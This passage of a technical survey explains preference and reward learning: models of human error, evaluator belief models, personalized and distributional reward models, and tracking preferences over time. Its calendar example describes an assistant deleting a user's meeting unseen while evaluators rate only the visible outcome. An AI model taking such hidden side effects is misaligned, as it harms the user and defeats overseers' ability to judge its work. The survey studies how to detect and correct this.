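In the lunch example, suppose someone is allergic to peanuts, so salad is worth 10 more to them than peanut noodles. The standard formula predicts that they will order the noodles about once in 22,000 choices. But if they also tap a button at random 1% of the time, they will order the noodles about once in 200 choices. If the assistant's model doesn't allow for these slips, it will infer a gap of only 5.3. It would infer the same figure if the true gap were 20, so it can't tell a strong dislike from a dangerous allergy.

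Christiano and colleagues fixed this error by allowing for random answers, but other errors are harder to anticipate. Standard models also assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, despite a lot of evidence against both assumptions.

A mild error doesn't always do this much damage. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested many models of bias from psychology and found that improving the model of the person can reduce the error in the inferred reward. A bias can even help the inference if the model accounts for it. In one of their examples, a person chooses between two rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows their preference.

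Unknown beliefs add many more unknowns to the problem. In a world with ten situations and three actions, a person's choice probabilities provide 20 independent numbers, while Rawat and Rust count 321 unknowns in the person's rewards, patience and beliefs about what each action will lead to. Economists often deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs match the true odds.

### When evaluators are mistaken about what happened

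That assumption is hard to defend when people judge a system whose work they can't fully see or understand. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Their positive feedback rewarded the wrong behaviour.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating such feedback as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened. If the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, their approval is evidence that holding the ball is good.

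Their model starts with what the system did, $\xi$. This has features, such as "lunch arrived on time". If $\lambda_i(\xi)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present and $R_i$ is how much the person values it, the true value of the behaviour is

$$G(\xi) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\xi)\, R_i$$

The evaluator receives an observation $o$, such as a video or a notification, and forms a belief $\epsilon_i(o)$ about how strongly each feature is present. They then rate the behaviour they believe in:

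$$G_O(o) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\, R_i$$

A designer who knows the evaluator's beliefs can infer $R$ from the ratings, then use $R$ to evaluate what the system actually did.

Suppose an assistant can get lunch delivered on time either by simply ordering it or by deleting a meeting from the person's calendar to make room for the delivery. The person values an on-time lunch at 2 and a deleted meeting at −5, but sees only a notification that lunch has arrived.

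| What the assistant did | What the person believes | Rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered lunch | Lunch arrived on time | 2 | 2 |
| Ordered lunch and deleted a meeting | Lunch arrived on time | 2 | −3 |

A system that takes the ratings at face value learns that both outcomes are worth 2. With the belief model, the assistant learns that lunch on time is worth 2, but that the ratings contain no information about deleted meetings. The second outcome could therefore be worth −3, 2 or 7.

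Lang and Forré define the *ambiguity* as the set of all differences between the true values and other values that fit the feedback equally well. In this example, the difference is always zero for the ordinary lunch and can be any number for the lunch with a deleted meeting. A belief model is *complete* if the difference must be zero for everything the system could do, so the feedback determines all the values. This holds whenever the true features of each possible behaviour are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the evaluator believed in at some point.

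Suppose the person opens their calendar after one lunch, sees that a meeting is missing, and gives a rating of −3. Since lunch is worth 2, the deletion must be worth −5. The belief model is now complete, and the assistant can correctly value all the earlier deletions, even though the person rated those lunches well. Lang and Forré give a similar example in which an evaluator misses a security flaw in one program but notices one in another.

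The designer has to know which features matter and what the evaluator believed, which is difficult. Lang and Forré therefore also consider a belief model that *covers* the true one, meaning it can express all the values and ratings that the true one can. If a covering model is complete, any rewards in it that fit the ratings lead to the right values, even if the designer never learns the true belief model. But a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so completeness is harder to achieve. Lang and Forré suggest building one from a large AI model's internal representations, but this proposal is preliminary and their paper doesn't test it.

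Collecting more ratings doesn't make up for a poor belief model. Errors in the learning system's own beliefs have a similar effect. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, these errors add a term to the error in the learned reward, separate from the usual error from having few comparisons.

### Beliefs about what the system can do

Evaluators also have beliefs about a system's abilities. Suppose an assistant offers to phone a new restaurant that doesn't take orders online. The person may say no because they expect the assistant to bungle the call, and the assistant may wrongly conclude that they dislike the restaurant.

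Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, extend the regret model to cover people's beliefs about how the system will act. The regret model values an action on the assumption that the system will act perfectly afterwards, whereas the extended model uses the behaviour the person expects. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but not if it drives clumsily.

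In an online study, they tested whether these beliefs affect people's preferences. They randomly assigned participants to watch a video of a self-driving car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and left less room for error.

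Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group. People who had seen the bad driving preferred the cautious clips more strongly than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that a random person from the bad-driving group would be more cautious than a random person from the good-driving group about two times in three, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

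The study is decent evidence that a short video can change preferences, but weaker evidence about why. Watching a crash might make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so the effect on less confident answers could differ.

Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid with cliffs, using preferences from simulated labelers, and found that its score depended on how reliably the labelers believed it could move. When the agent always moved as intended, it scored 7.9 if the labelers assumed this and 3.5 if they thought half its moves were random. When half its moves were random, it scored −7.4 if the labelers knew this and −8.5 if they assumed perfect control, because it then learned to walk too close to the cliffs. But accurate beliefs weren't always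 best. When 10% of its moves were random, the agent did better if the labelers assumed none were.

### What a practitioner can do

The most direct remedy is to show evaluators more of what the system did, such as a list of every change it made. They don't have to see everything each time, since one visible deletion was enough in the calendar example. A designer with a limited budget should therefore look for consequences that evaluators never notice and show them some cases of each. Even full access may not be enough, since the evaluator in Lang and Forré's code example could see the whole program and still missed the flaw.

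Dandekar and colleagues suggest addressing evaluators' beliefs about the system's abilities by telling them about its known limitations, or by showing them its latest behaviour at intervals during training.

A designer can also ask evaluators what they think happened. Suppose the person says there is a 20% chance that the assistant deleted a meeting, and rates the lunch at 1. If lunch on time is worth 2, then $2 + 0.2R = 1$, so a deleted meeting is worth −5. The assistant has learned how bad a deletion would be, even though the person never saw one. It is better to ask at the time of the rating, because people are poor at reconstructing their reasons afterwards.

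An assistant can keep several models of a person and update the probability of each. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models that play repeated games. It infers their preferences together with their tendencies to repeat earlier moves, plan only one step ahead or make random mistakes, so the estimated preferences reflect uncertainty about the errors.

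Suppose the assistant thinks the person is four times as likely to be a healthy type as a careful quick type who thinks salad arrives first. Both types would order salad 88% of the time, so the odds stay at four to one no matter how many salads the person orders. One answer to the question "Which lunch do you think will arrive first?" could change the odds.

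## Modelling differences between people that the data does not label

Developers usually train a reward model on labels from many people, without information about who gave each label or why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity, mood or criteria. For example, one public dataset from Anthropic mixes comparisons in which people picked the more helpful answer with others in which they picked the less harmful one.

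### What one reward model learns from a mixed group

Suppose a caterer has to choose one lunch for an office. For 80% of the staff, peanut noodles are worth 1 unit more than salad. The other 20% are allergic to peanuts, so salad is worth 10 units more to them. Nobody makes mistakes when choosing between the two.

Noodles win 80% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model gives them a reward about 1.4 higher than salad. But serving noodles instead of salad raises welfare by 1 for 80% of people and lowers it by 10 for the other 20%, which changes average welfare by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. The well-off customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to leave out information that a minority badly needs.

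More comparisons wouldn't help. If the 20% merely disliked peanuts, and salad were worth only 2 more to them than noodles, everyone would make the same choices, but noodles would be better on average by 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons like these.

As with a single person, occasional mistakes can make the comparisons more informative, provided the mistakes follow the assumed formula. Noodles win 58% of the comparisons with a rationality parameter of 1 but only 47% with a parameter of 0.1, because the majority's mild preference then has almost no effect on choices, while the allergy still does.

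With more than two options, the reward model's ranking follows a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An option's score is its average chance of beating another option:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of options. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks options in this order, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any option any score.

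Now suppose the caterer adds four more lunches. The majority rank noodles first, salad second and the new lunches below both. The allergic staff rank salad first and noodles last. Noodles still beat every other lunch 80% of the time. Salad beats noodles 20% of the time and each new lunch 100% of the time, an average of 84%, so the reward model now ranks salad first, although nobody has changed their mind about salad or noodles. In RLHF, the ranking of two answers can likewise depend on which other answers the developer happened to sample.

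The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If slightly more than 5% of the office, all of them noodle lovers, pretend that salad is their least favourite lunch, noodles come first again.

Hidden context is often harmless. If people's rewards vary randomly around each option's average, and in the same way for every option, the Borda count normally gives the same ranking as average welfare. The allergy example does not meet this condition because people's rewards vary far more for noodles than for salad.

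Average welfare isn't obviously the right target either. It assumes that a one-unit gain in welfare means the same for everyone, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a developer who pools comparisons has still chosen a voting rule, usually without realising it.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

Distributional preference learning gives each option a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each option. The probability that $a$ beats $b$ is then

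$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training uses maximum likelihood, as usual. A second version gives a probability to each of several fixed reward levels, so it can represent two separate groups of people.

Comparisons can show that people's preferences differ even when the data doesn't record who made each one. In the office with six lunches, salad always beats the four new lunches, and noodles beat salad 80% of the time. If each lunch had a single reward shared by everyone, noodles would beat the new lunches nearly every time. They win only 80% of the time, which makes sense if noodles are worth a lot to some people and very little to others.

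Collecting more labels of the same kind, even an unlimited number, would not reduce this spread. When the spread is wide, the developer should instead read the affected answers and look for the missing variable. If that variable is the purpose of the comparison, the developer can record it and give it to the reward model.

For a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues measure the share of the variation in reward that the visible features explain:

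$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]}$$

On Anthropic's dataset, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two together. The method therefore detected the mixture without information about which labels were for helpfulness and which were for harmlessness.

A system can also handle a wide spread cautiously by scoring each answer at the low end of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with people about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

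| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both sets of labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional with fixed levels, average reward | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional with fixed levels, lowest 1% of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from the caution, since the distributional model did worse than the ordinary one when it used the average reward. But a cautious system would choose a bland joke over one that half of people love and half hate, because the divisive joke's rewards are widely spread. The spread also shows how often people rank an option low, but not how much they would lose by getting it.

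### Inferring a latent vector for each user

A spread shows that people differ, but an assistant serving one person needs an estimate of what that person wants. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes each user by a latent vector $z$, a short list of numbers whose meaning the system learns in training. The reward becomes $r(x,y,z)$, so the same answer can score differently for different users.

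In the lunch example, $z$ would be the person's type, and Bayes' rule gives a 77% probability of "healthy" after one salad. When $z$ is a long vector and the reward model is a neural network, the exact calculation is impractical because it averages over every possible $z$. Variational preference learning therefore trains a second network, the *encoder*, to approximate the result. The encoder takes a few of the user's comparisons, $D_u$, and outputs a normal distribution $q(z \mid D_u)$ with a mean and a variance for each number in the vector.

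The encoder and the reward model train together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer that user $u$ chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The first term measures how well the reward model predicts the user's choices, given a $z$ drawn from the encoder's distribution. This term trains the encoder to put useful information about the user into $z$.

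The second term penalises the encoder for moving away from the prior $p(z)$, a standard normal distribution. This keeps the encoder's estimate of a user's $z$ uncertain when it has only a handful of labels. It also keeps users' values of $z$ within the region that the prior covers, which matters because the policy trains on values drawn from the prior. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

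To apply this to language models, Poddar and colleagues use an existing model to turn each prompt and answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text. The encoder combines the embeddings of the user's labelled pairs, and the reward model takes the embedding of a new answer and $z$ as input. The only information the method needs beyond what ordinary RLHF uses is which labels came from the same person.

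Some versions discard the uncertainty that the encoder estimates. The version in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) sets the variance to zero during evaluation, so it represents each user as a single point, whether they gave one label or fifty.

### Making rewards comparable across users

Comparisons don't determine the size of a user's rewards. If someone picks salad over pizza every time, a larger gap between the two rewards always fits the data slightly better, so the gap could be 5 or 20 when training stops. Its size then depends on how consistent the person was and how long training lasted, as well as how much they care.

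This causes trouble when one policy has to learn to serve everyone. Users with large rewards dominate the training, and the developer can't find where users disagree by comparing their scores. Poddar and colleagues replace each reward with the probability that the user would prefer the option to others in the data:

$$\tilde r(y,z) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(y,z) - r(y',z)\big)\big]$$

The rescaled rewards all lie between 0 and 1. When the only comparison is between salad and pizza, a user with a gap of 2 gets rewards of 0.88 and 0.12, and a user with a gap of 20 gets almost exactly 1 and 0. In simulated robot tasks, policies trained on the rescaled rewards served users better.

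However, the rescaled reward is each user's own Borda score, which is reasonable for an assistant that serves one person at a time. If a caterer added these scores across the office, each allergic employee would again count for little more than each noodle lover.

### When the model ignores the latent vector

Poddar and colleagues tested variational preference learning on simulated users built from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One simulated user always preferred the more helpful answer and another the more honest one. With reward models based on GPT-2, the method predicted 75% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for a single shared reward. With four types of user, the figures were 61% and 53%. The researchers had removed pairs of answers on which all the users agreed, which makes the shared reward look worse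 than it would have with them included.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeated the comparison with newer Llama 3 models and found that the advantage disappeared. With four types of user and the smaller model, the method scored 57.0% and the shared reward 57.1%.

The encoder's output no longer carried any information about the users, a failure called *posterior collapse*. Returning the prior for every user avoids the whole penalty, so it lowers the training loss if the reward model predicts just as well without $z$. Kim and Kim suggest that $z$ is noisy early in training, so the reward model learns to rely on the prompt and answer instead. With four types of user, they found that no part of the latent vector varied between users at any of the three penalty weights they tried.

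Their solution uses a fictitious opposite for each user, whose choices are all reversed. In runs that worked, reversing the choices flipped the sign of the encoder's mean and left its variance alone. In collapsed runs, reversing them changed nothing. Kim and Kim add a training term that rewards the first pattern:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \eta\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

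Training minimises this term, where $\mu$ is the mean, $\ell$ is the logarithm of the variance, and $\eta$ balances the two parts. The cosine is −1 for opposite vectors and 1 for vectors that point the same way. With this term and two changes to the network, accuracy with four types of user rose to between 61.5% and 62.5%, and the latent vector never collapsed.

An active latent vector doesn't guarantee better predictions. At one setting with two types of user, 88% of the original method's latent vector was active, but accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 62.3% for the shared reward. Kim and Kim also use a more direct check, replacing a user's latent vector with random noise. If the predictions don't get worse, the model isn't using the vector to personalise them.

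### Sharing what users have in common

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, assume that everyone's reward is a weighted mix of a few shared ones:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Each $\phi_k$ scores answers for a different style, such as conciseness or formality, and the user's weights $w_{u,k}$ add up to one. For a new user, we then only have to learn a set of weights instead of a whole reward function.

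The method represents the user and each style as normal distributions in the same space. Each comparison the user makes produces a normal distribution, and the method multiplies these to get the user's distribution. Narrower distributions have more influence on the result, which narrows as labels accumulate. A style gets more weight if its distribution is close to the user's in both mean and spread.

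The model's predictions also become less confident when the styles disagree. If $\Delta\phi_k$ is the reward gap between two answers under style $k$, the method computes the weighted mean $m$ and variance $v$ of these gaps, then predicts

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

Suppose the two styles are the healthy and quick reward functions, in which salad's reward exceeds pizza's by 2 and −1 respectively, and the weights are 77% and 23%. Using only the mean gap in the Bradley–Terry model gives a 79% chance of salad. The corrected formula gives 73%, close to the 74% that Bayes' rule gives for someone with a 77% chance of being a healthy type.

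But 79% is right for a person who cares about both things and gives health 77% of the weight. The formula uses the same weights for both people, so it treats mixed values as uncertainty.

Lee and colleagues tested several methods on users who were not in the training data. On PersonalLLM, a set of simulated users, their own method predicted 95.1% of choices correctly when preferences were most diverse, compared with 90.5% for a shared reward. On the real ratings in PRISM, their method predicted 61.6% and the shared reward 60.2%. Variational preference learning did worse than the shared reward on both, at 86.9% and 58.8%.

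The new method's probabilities were also more reliable on PRISM, where the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. This improvement may be more useful to an assistant than the small gain in accuracy, because the assistant has to decide when it knows enough to act.

### Learning from an anonymous crowd

Sometimes a developer doesn't know which labels came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in simulated control tasks such as driving and moving a robot arm. The method represents each behaviour as an embedding and subtracts the rejected behaviour's embedding from the preferred one's. It then applies principal component analysis to these differences to extract the few directions in which they vary most. It keeps both ends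 of each direction because one user may like fast driving and another slow.

A new user labels some pairs, and each direction gets a weight based on how well it predicts those labels:

$$k_i \propto \exp\big(\text{average of } \log \sigma(w_i^\top(\phi_{\text{preferred}} - \phi_{\text{rejected}}))\big)$$

Here $w_i$ is a direction and $\phi$ is an embedding. This method averages the logarithms instead of adding them as Bayes' rule would, so it doesn't grow more certain as labels accumulate. In the lunch example, "healthy" would have a weight of 77% after one salad or a hundred.

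The directions also reflect people's preferences less than they seem to. Reversing a label only flips the sign of a difference, and PCA treats opposite directions as the same. The crowd's labels therefore affect the directions only through the average difference, which PCA subtracts first. The approach should work when behaviours differ mainly in ways people care about, as when a robot arm can reach for one of four targets. In that task, it predicted 93.5% of new users' choices without using identities, compared with 52% for variational preference learning, which used them.

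Kalra and colleagues tested a kitchen robot with simulated users who each wanted a different task done. Predicting choices was much easier than acting on them. The percentages are averages over the users.

| | Without identities | With identities |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks: choices predicted | 90% | 100% |
| Two tasks: robot does the right one | 33% | 83% |
| Four tasks: choices predicted | 72% | 78% |
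| Four tasks: robot does the right one | 5% | 66% |

With four tasks, losing the identities lowered accuracy by only six percentage points, but the robot almost never did what the user wanted. A developer who tested only the reward model would have missed this failure.

### Writing the preferences down

A latent vector is hard for its user to check. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) instead stores preferences as written rules. A language model reads sample requests, asks the user about preferences that would affect the choice, and turns the answers into rules such as "Always serve drinks cold." It consults the user again if its accuracy drops unexpectedly, and accepts a revised rule only if it wouldn't make earlier decisions less accurate. The method assumes that the user says whether each decision was right and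 that their preferences are stable.

Even a clear rule can distort what someone said. In one published example, a user asks to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and the system writes "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch." That rule would wrongly exclude a 1 pm coffee for someone who finishes lunch at noon. But the user can spot and correct this mistake, which they couldn't do with a vector.

On three simulated benchmarks, the rules led to the preferred action in 83%, 48% and 67% of cases, compared with 50%, 28% and 31% for a language model given no information about the user. In a study with 30 people, the method chose correctly in 84% of familiar situations and 87% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 70% and 85% for an alternative that kept the raw conversation. Hyk and Saisubramanian used one fixed preference profile throughout, so the study is better evidence that the system can extract rules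 from real conversations than that it can discover people's own preferences.

Fixed rules also work poorly for people who want different things in different situations, such as short answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a new description of the user and a scoring guide for each request. To help with new users, the system averages in scores based on the preferences of similar people, which added about 3% to its performance on personalisation benchmarks.

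### Inferring intent from the request

The hidden context may also lie in the request. Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A-IPO*, train a module to infer the intent behind each prompt, with help from sub-questions and facts retrieved from Wikipedia. They then add a bonus for answers that match the intent $I$:

$$r'(x,y,I) = r(x,y,I) + \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(y,I)$$

The function $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar the answer is to the intent, and here $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. If the preferred answer matches the intent better than the rejected one does, the bonus widens the gap between them. If the module infers the intent incorrectly, the bonus can favour the wrong answer.

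A new user gives no labels, but somebody has to label the intents in the training data. Wang and colleagues report improvements of up to 24.8 percentage points in win rate on a new benchmark of culturally varied requests, and up to 45.6 in how well answers match the intent. The win rate is more convincing, because the training directly rewards answers for matching the intent.

In one of their examples, the question is which drink most likely caused the liver disease of someone named Ali Khalid. The module is supposed to use the cultural context, which an ordinary model would miss. But a name is weak evidence about what an individual drinks, and a system that relies on it can apply a stereotype.

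The methods ask quite different things of a new user:

| Method | Main assumption | What a new user provides | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational preference learning (Poddar and colleagues) | A few labels from one person reveal a stable latent vector | 2–8 comparisons in the language tests | Simulated users, with text and robots |
| Variational reward factorization (Lee and colleagues) | Users mix a small set of shared styles | 1–9 comparisons in one test on PRISM | Simulated users and real ratings |
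| Anonymous crowds (Kalra and colleagues) | Preferences combine a few directions in which behaviours vary | 15–250 comparisons, depending on the task | Simulated control tasks |
| Rules from conversation (Hyk and Saisubramanian) | People can explain stable preferences | Up to 10 answers in simulation or 5 in the user study, then feedback on decisions | Simulated users and 30 people |
| Intent-conditioned optimization (Wang and colleagues) | The prompt reveals the intent | Only the prompt | Cultural, adversarial and opinion benchmarks |

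### Confusing who asks with what they ask

People choose their own requests, so differences between users get mixed up with differences between topics. Suppose healthy types use the assistant only at weekends and quick types only on workdays. A model could fit the data by assigning the two groups different lunch preferences, or by assigning everyone a preference for salad at weekends and pizza on workdays. Both explanations fit equally well, however much of this data there is, but they predict different lunches for a healthy type who orders on a Tuesday.

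This also makes it easier for a model to ignore the latent vector, because the day already predicts the choice. Testing the model on more orders from the same people on their usual days wouldn't reveal the mistake. The developer needs different people to judge the same options, and at least some people to judge options outside their usual topics. Poddar and colleagues' language tests did this by drawing every user's questions from one small set.

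### Too few labels per user

Two salads in a row raise an assistant's belief that a person is the healthy type from 50% to 91%. But a person of that type orders one salad and one pizza about 21% of the time, which lowers the belief from 50% to 35%. An assistant that commits to a type after two orders will often be wrong, even when only two types exist.

Many comparisons also provide no information about how users differ. One of Poddar and colleagues' datasets has two types of user who agree that birds are the best pets and rabbits the worst, but disagree about cats and dogs, so choosing a bird over a rabbit doesn't show which type a user is. Removing such pairs, as the researchers did for some tests, makes a few labels look more informative than they would be in practice. Data from each user can also be limited, as in PRISM, where users have only 5.7 conversations each on average.

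When labels are scarce, a good model should stay close to what it would do for an average user. Models don't always do this. In Lee and colleagues' results, variational preference learning did worse than no personalisation. Average performance can also hide the harm personalisation does to some people. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes an evaluation that measures fairness and unintended effects as well as performance.

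### Simulated users

Most of the large gains come from experiments with simulated users, whose preferences are much easier to learn than those of real people. A simulated user who always picks the more honest answer has only one value, never gets tired and doesn't change their mind. Real people are less consistent, as the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed.

Lee and colleagues found that personalisation gained 4.6 percentage points on the most diverse simulated users and 1.4 on the real people in PRISM. The smaller gain could mean that real people agree with each other more, that they answer less consistently, or that the method doesn't capture how they differ. Asking some of them the same questions twice, and giving several of them the same questions, would help separate these explanations.

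## Tracking preferences that change over time

Suppose someone orders salad all spring and pizza all summer. The models described so far would treat every order as noisy evidence about one fixed preference and infer that the person mildly prefers one of the two lunches. But the person may have strongly preferred salad until June and pizza after that.

### Predicting, then updating

To follow a change like this, the designer lets the latent variable depend on time and writes it as $\theta_t$. A *transition model* gives the probability of each new value of $\theta_t$ given the previous one, whatever caused the change. The feedback model still gives the probability of what the person does, given what they prefer at that moment. Together they form a *state-space model*, and the assistant takes two steps for each new piece of feedback $D_t$:

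$$\text{Predict:}\quad P(\theta_t \mid D_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\theta_{t-1}} P(\theta_t \mid \theta_{t-1})\,P(\theta_{t-1} \mid D_{1:t-1})$$

$$\text{Update:}\quad P(\theta_t \mid D_{1:t}) \propto P(D_t \mid \theta_t)\,P(\theta_t \mid D_{1:t-1})$$

The assistant predicts the person's current preferences, allowing that they may have changed since the last feedback. It then updates on new feedback with Bayes' rule, using the prediction as the prior.

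In the lunch example, let $H$ be the chance that the person's type switches between one meal and the next. If the probability that the person is the "healthy" type is $p$ after one meal, the predicted probability for the next meal is $(1-H)p + H(1-p)$. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derive an equivalent rule for judging which of two sources is producing a stream of noisy signals. Their rule is the best possible one when the chance of a switch is constant.

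Suppose the person orders ten salads and then starts ordering pizza:

| Assumed chance of change between meals | Belief in "healthy" after ten salads | After one pizza | After two pizzas | Pizzas needed to favour "quick" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.999% | 99.996% | 99.97% | 7 |
| 1% | 99.6% | 92% | 62% | 3 |
| 10% | 95% | 51% | 14% | 2 |
| 50% | 77% | 14% | 14% | 1 |

An assistant that assumes fixed preferences must see seven pizzas before it favours "quick", because the earlier salads raised its odds on "healthy" to about 142,000 to 1 and each pizza divides those odds by only six. If the assistant allows a 10% chance of change between meals, two pizzas are enough. Its confidence that "healthy" will still be the preference at the next meal can never exceed 90%, so a hundred salads would leave it hardly any surer than ten.

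An assistant that assumes fixed preferences also takes longer to notice a change when it has a longer record. If a healthy type orders lunch every workday for a year and then becomes a quick type, the assistant would typically need about 200 more lunches to notice. An assistant that allows a 10% chance of change would usually notice within a few lunches.

But this assistant also reacts to passing whims. A healthy type picks pizza 12% of the time, so one who orders every workday will pick it twice in a row three or four times a year without any change in preferences. Each time, this assistant would wrongly order pizza for the next lunch, while the fixed-preference assistant would keep ordering salad.

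Glaze and colleagues show that this trade-off is most severe when each observation is weak evidence, and eases as the evidence gets stronger. Better feedback may therefore help more than a better estimate of $H$. $H$ is also hard to estimate, because someone whose lunch preference changes once a year gives the assistant very few changes to learn from. Pooling data from many people helps if their preferences change at similar rates.

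The designer must also decide whether $H$ applies to each meal or to each day. If there is a 10% chance of change every workday and the person takes two weeks off, the belief in "healthy" falls from 95% to 55% before they order anything. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how people change through long use of chatbots, warns that language models may instead judge time by the amount of text. Ten worrying messages in one conversation could be idle curiosity, but one a week for ten weeks could be a sign of a serious problem.

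### Gradual drift

People don't always change type overnight. Someone might slowly come to care more about health, and a designer can represent this with a *random walk*, in which the reward gap $g$ between salad and pizza moves a little between meals:

$$g_t = g_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, q)$$

The variance $q$ controls how fast the gap can move. A small $q$ suits tastes that develop with experience, because the assistant averages over many meals and mostly ignores whims. It works poorly for someone just diagnosed with coeliac disease, because the assistant would take weeks to catch up. A switching model handles that sudden change much better, but it has to represent a slow drift as a jump.

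Learning can be sensitive to the choice of $q$. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies a random walk to the parameters of a neural network that learns rewards from comparisons. A variance of 0.0001 worked, but much larger values stopped the network from learning, presumably because it lost old information faster than new comparisons arrived.

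Even a well-tuned tracker lags behind changing preferences. *PREFER* (2026), which describes a system that writes personalised summaries of reviews, simulates a user whose interest moves steadily from one aspect of a product to another. The system's estimates lagged because feedback came only after each summary. A version that chose its material partly at random recovered better than one that didn't. If a system shows people only what it already expects them to like, it gets little evidence that their preferences have changed.

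### Discounting old feedback

The simplest approach is to give old feedback less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, did this for direct preference optimization, the variant of RLHF without a separate reward model. They start from a Bradley–Terry model whose reward can change over time, and estimate the present reward by minimising

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i) - r(x_i,y_i')\big)$$

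Here $T$ is the present, $t_i$ is when the person preferred $y_i$ to $y_i'$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, a comparison made 50 time steps before the latest one counts about 8% as much.

The main advantage is that the designer doesn't have to describe how preferences change. Son and colleagues assume only a limit on the total amount of change, which could happen all at once or gradually. The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee, because their bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, while standard bounds for fixed preferences shrink with the square root. Halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times as much data instead of four.

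The experiments used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. In one test, an automatic judge supplied the older labels and a different judge supplied the newer ones. When the switch came late and most labels flipped, discounting older labels predicted the new preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than the ordinary method. The gain was about 10 points when preferences shifted gradually, and discounting matched the ordinary method when preferences stayed the same. Adding the date to each prompt so that the model could learn the change barely helped.
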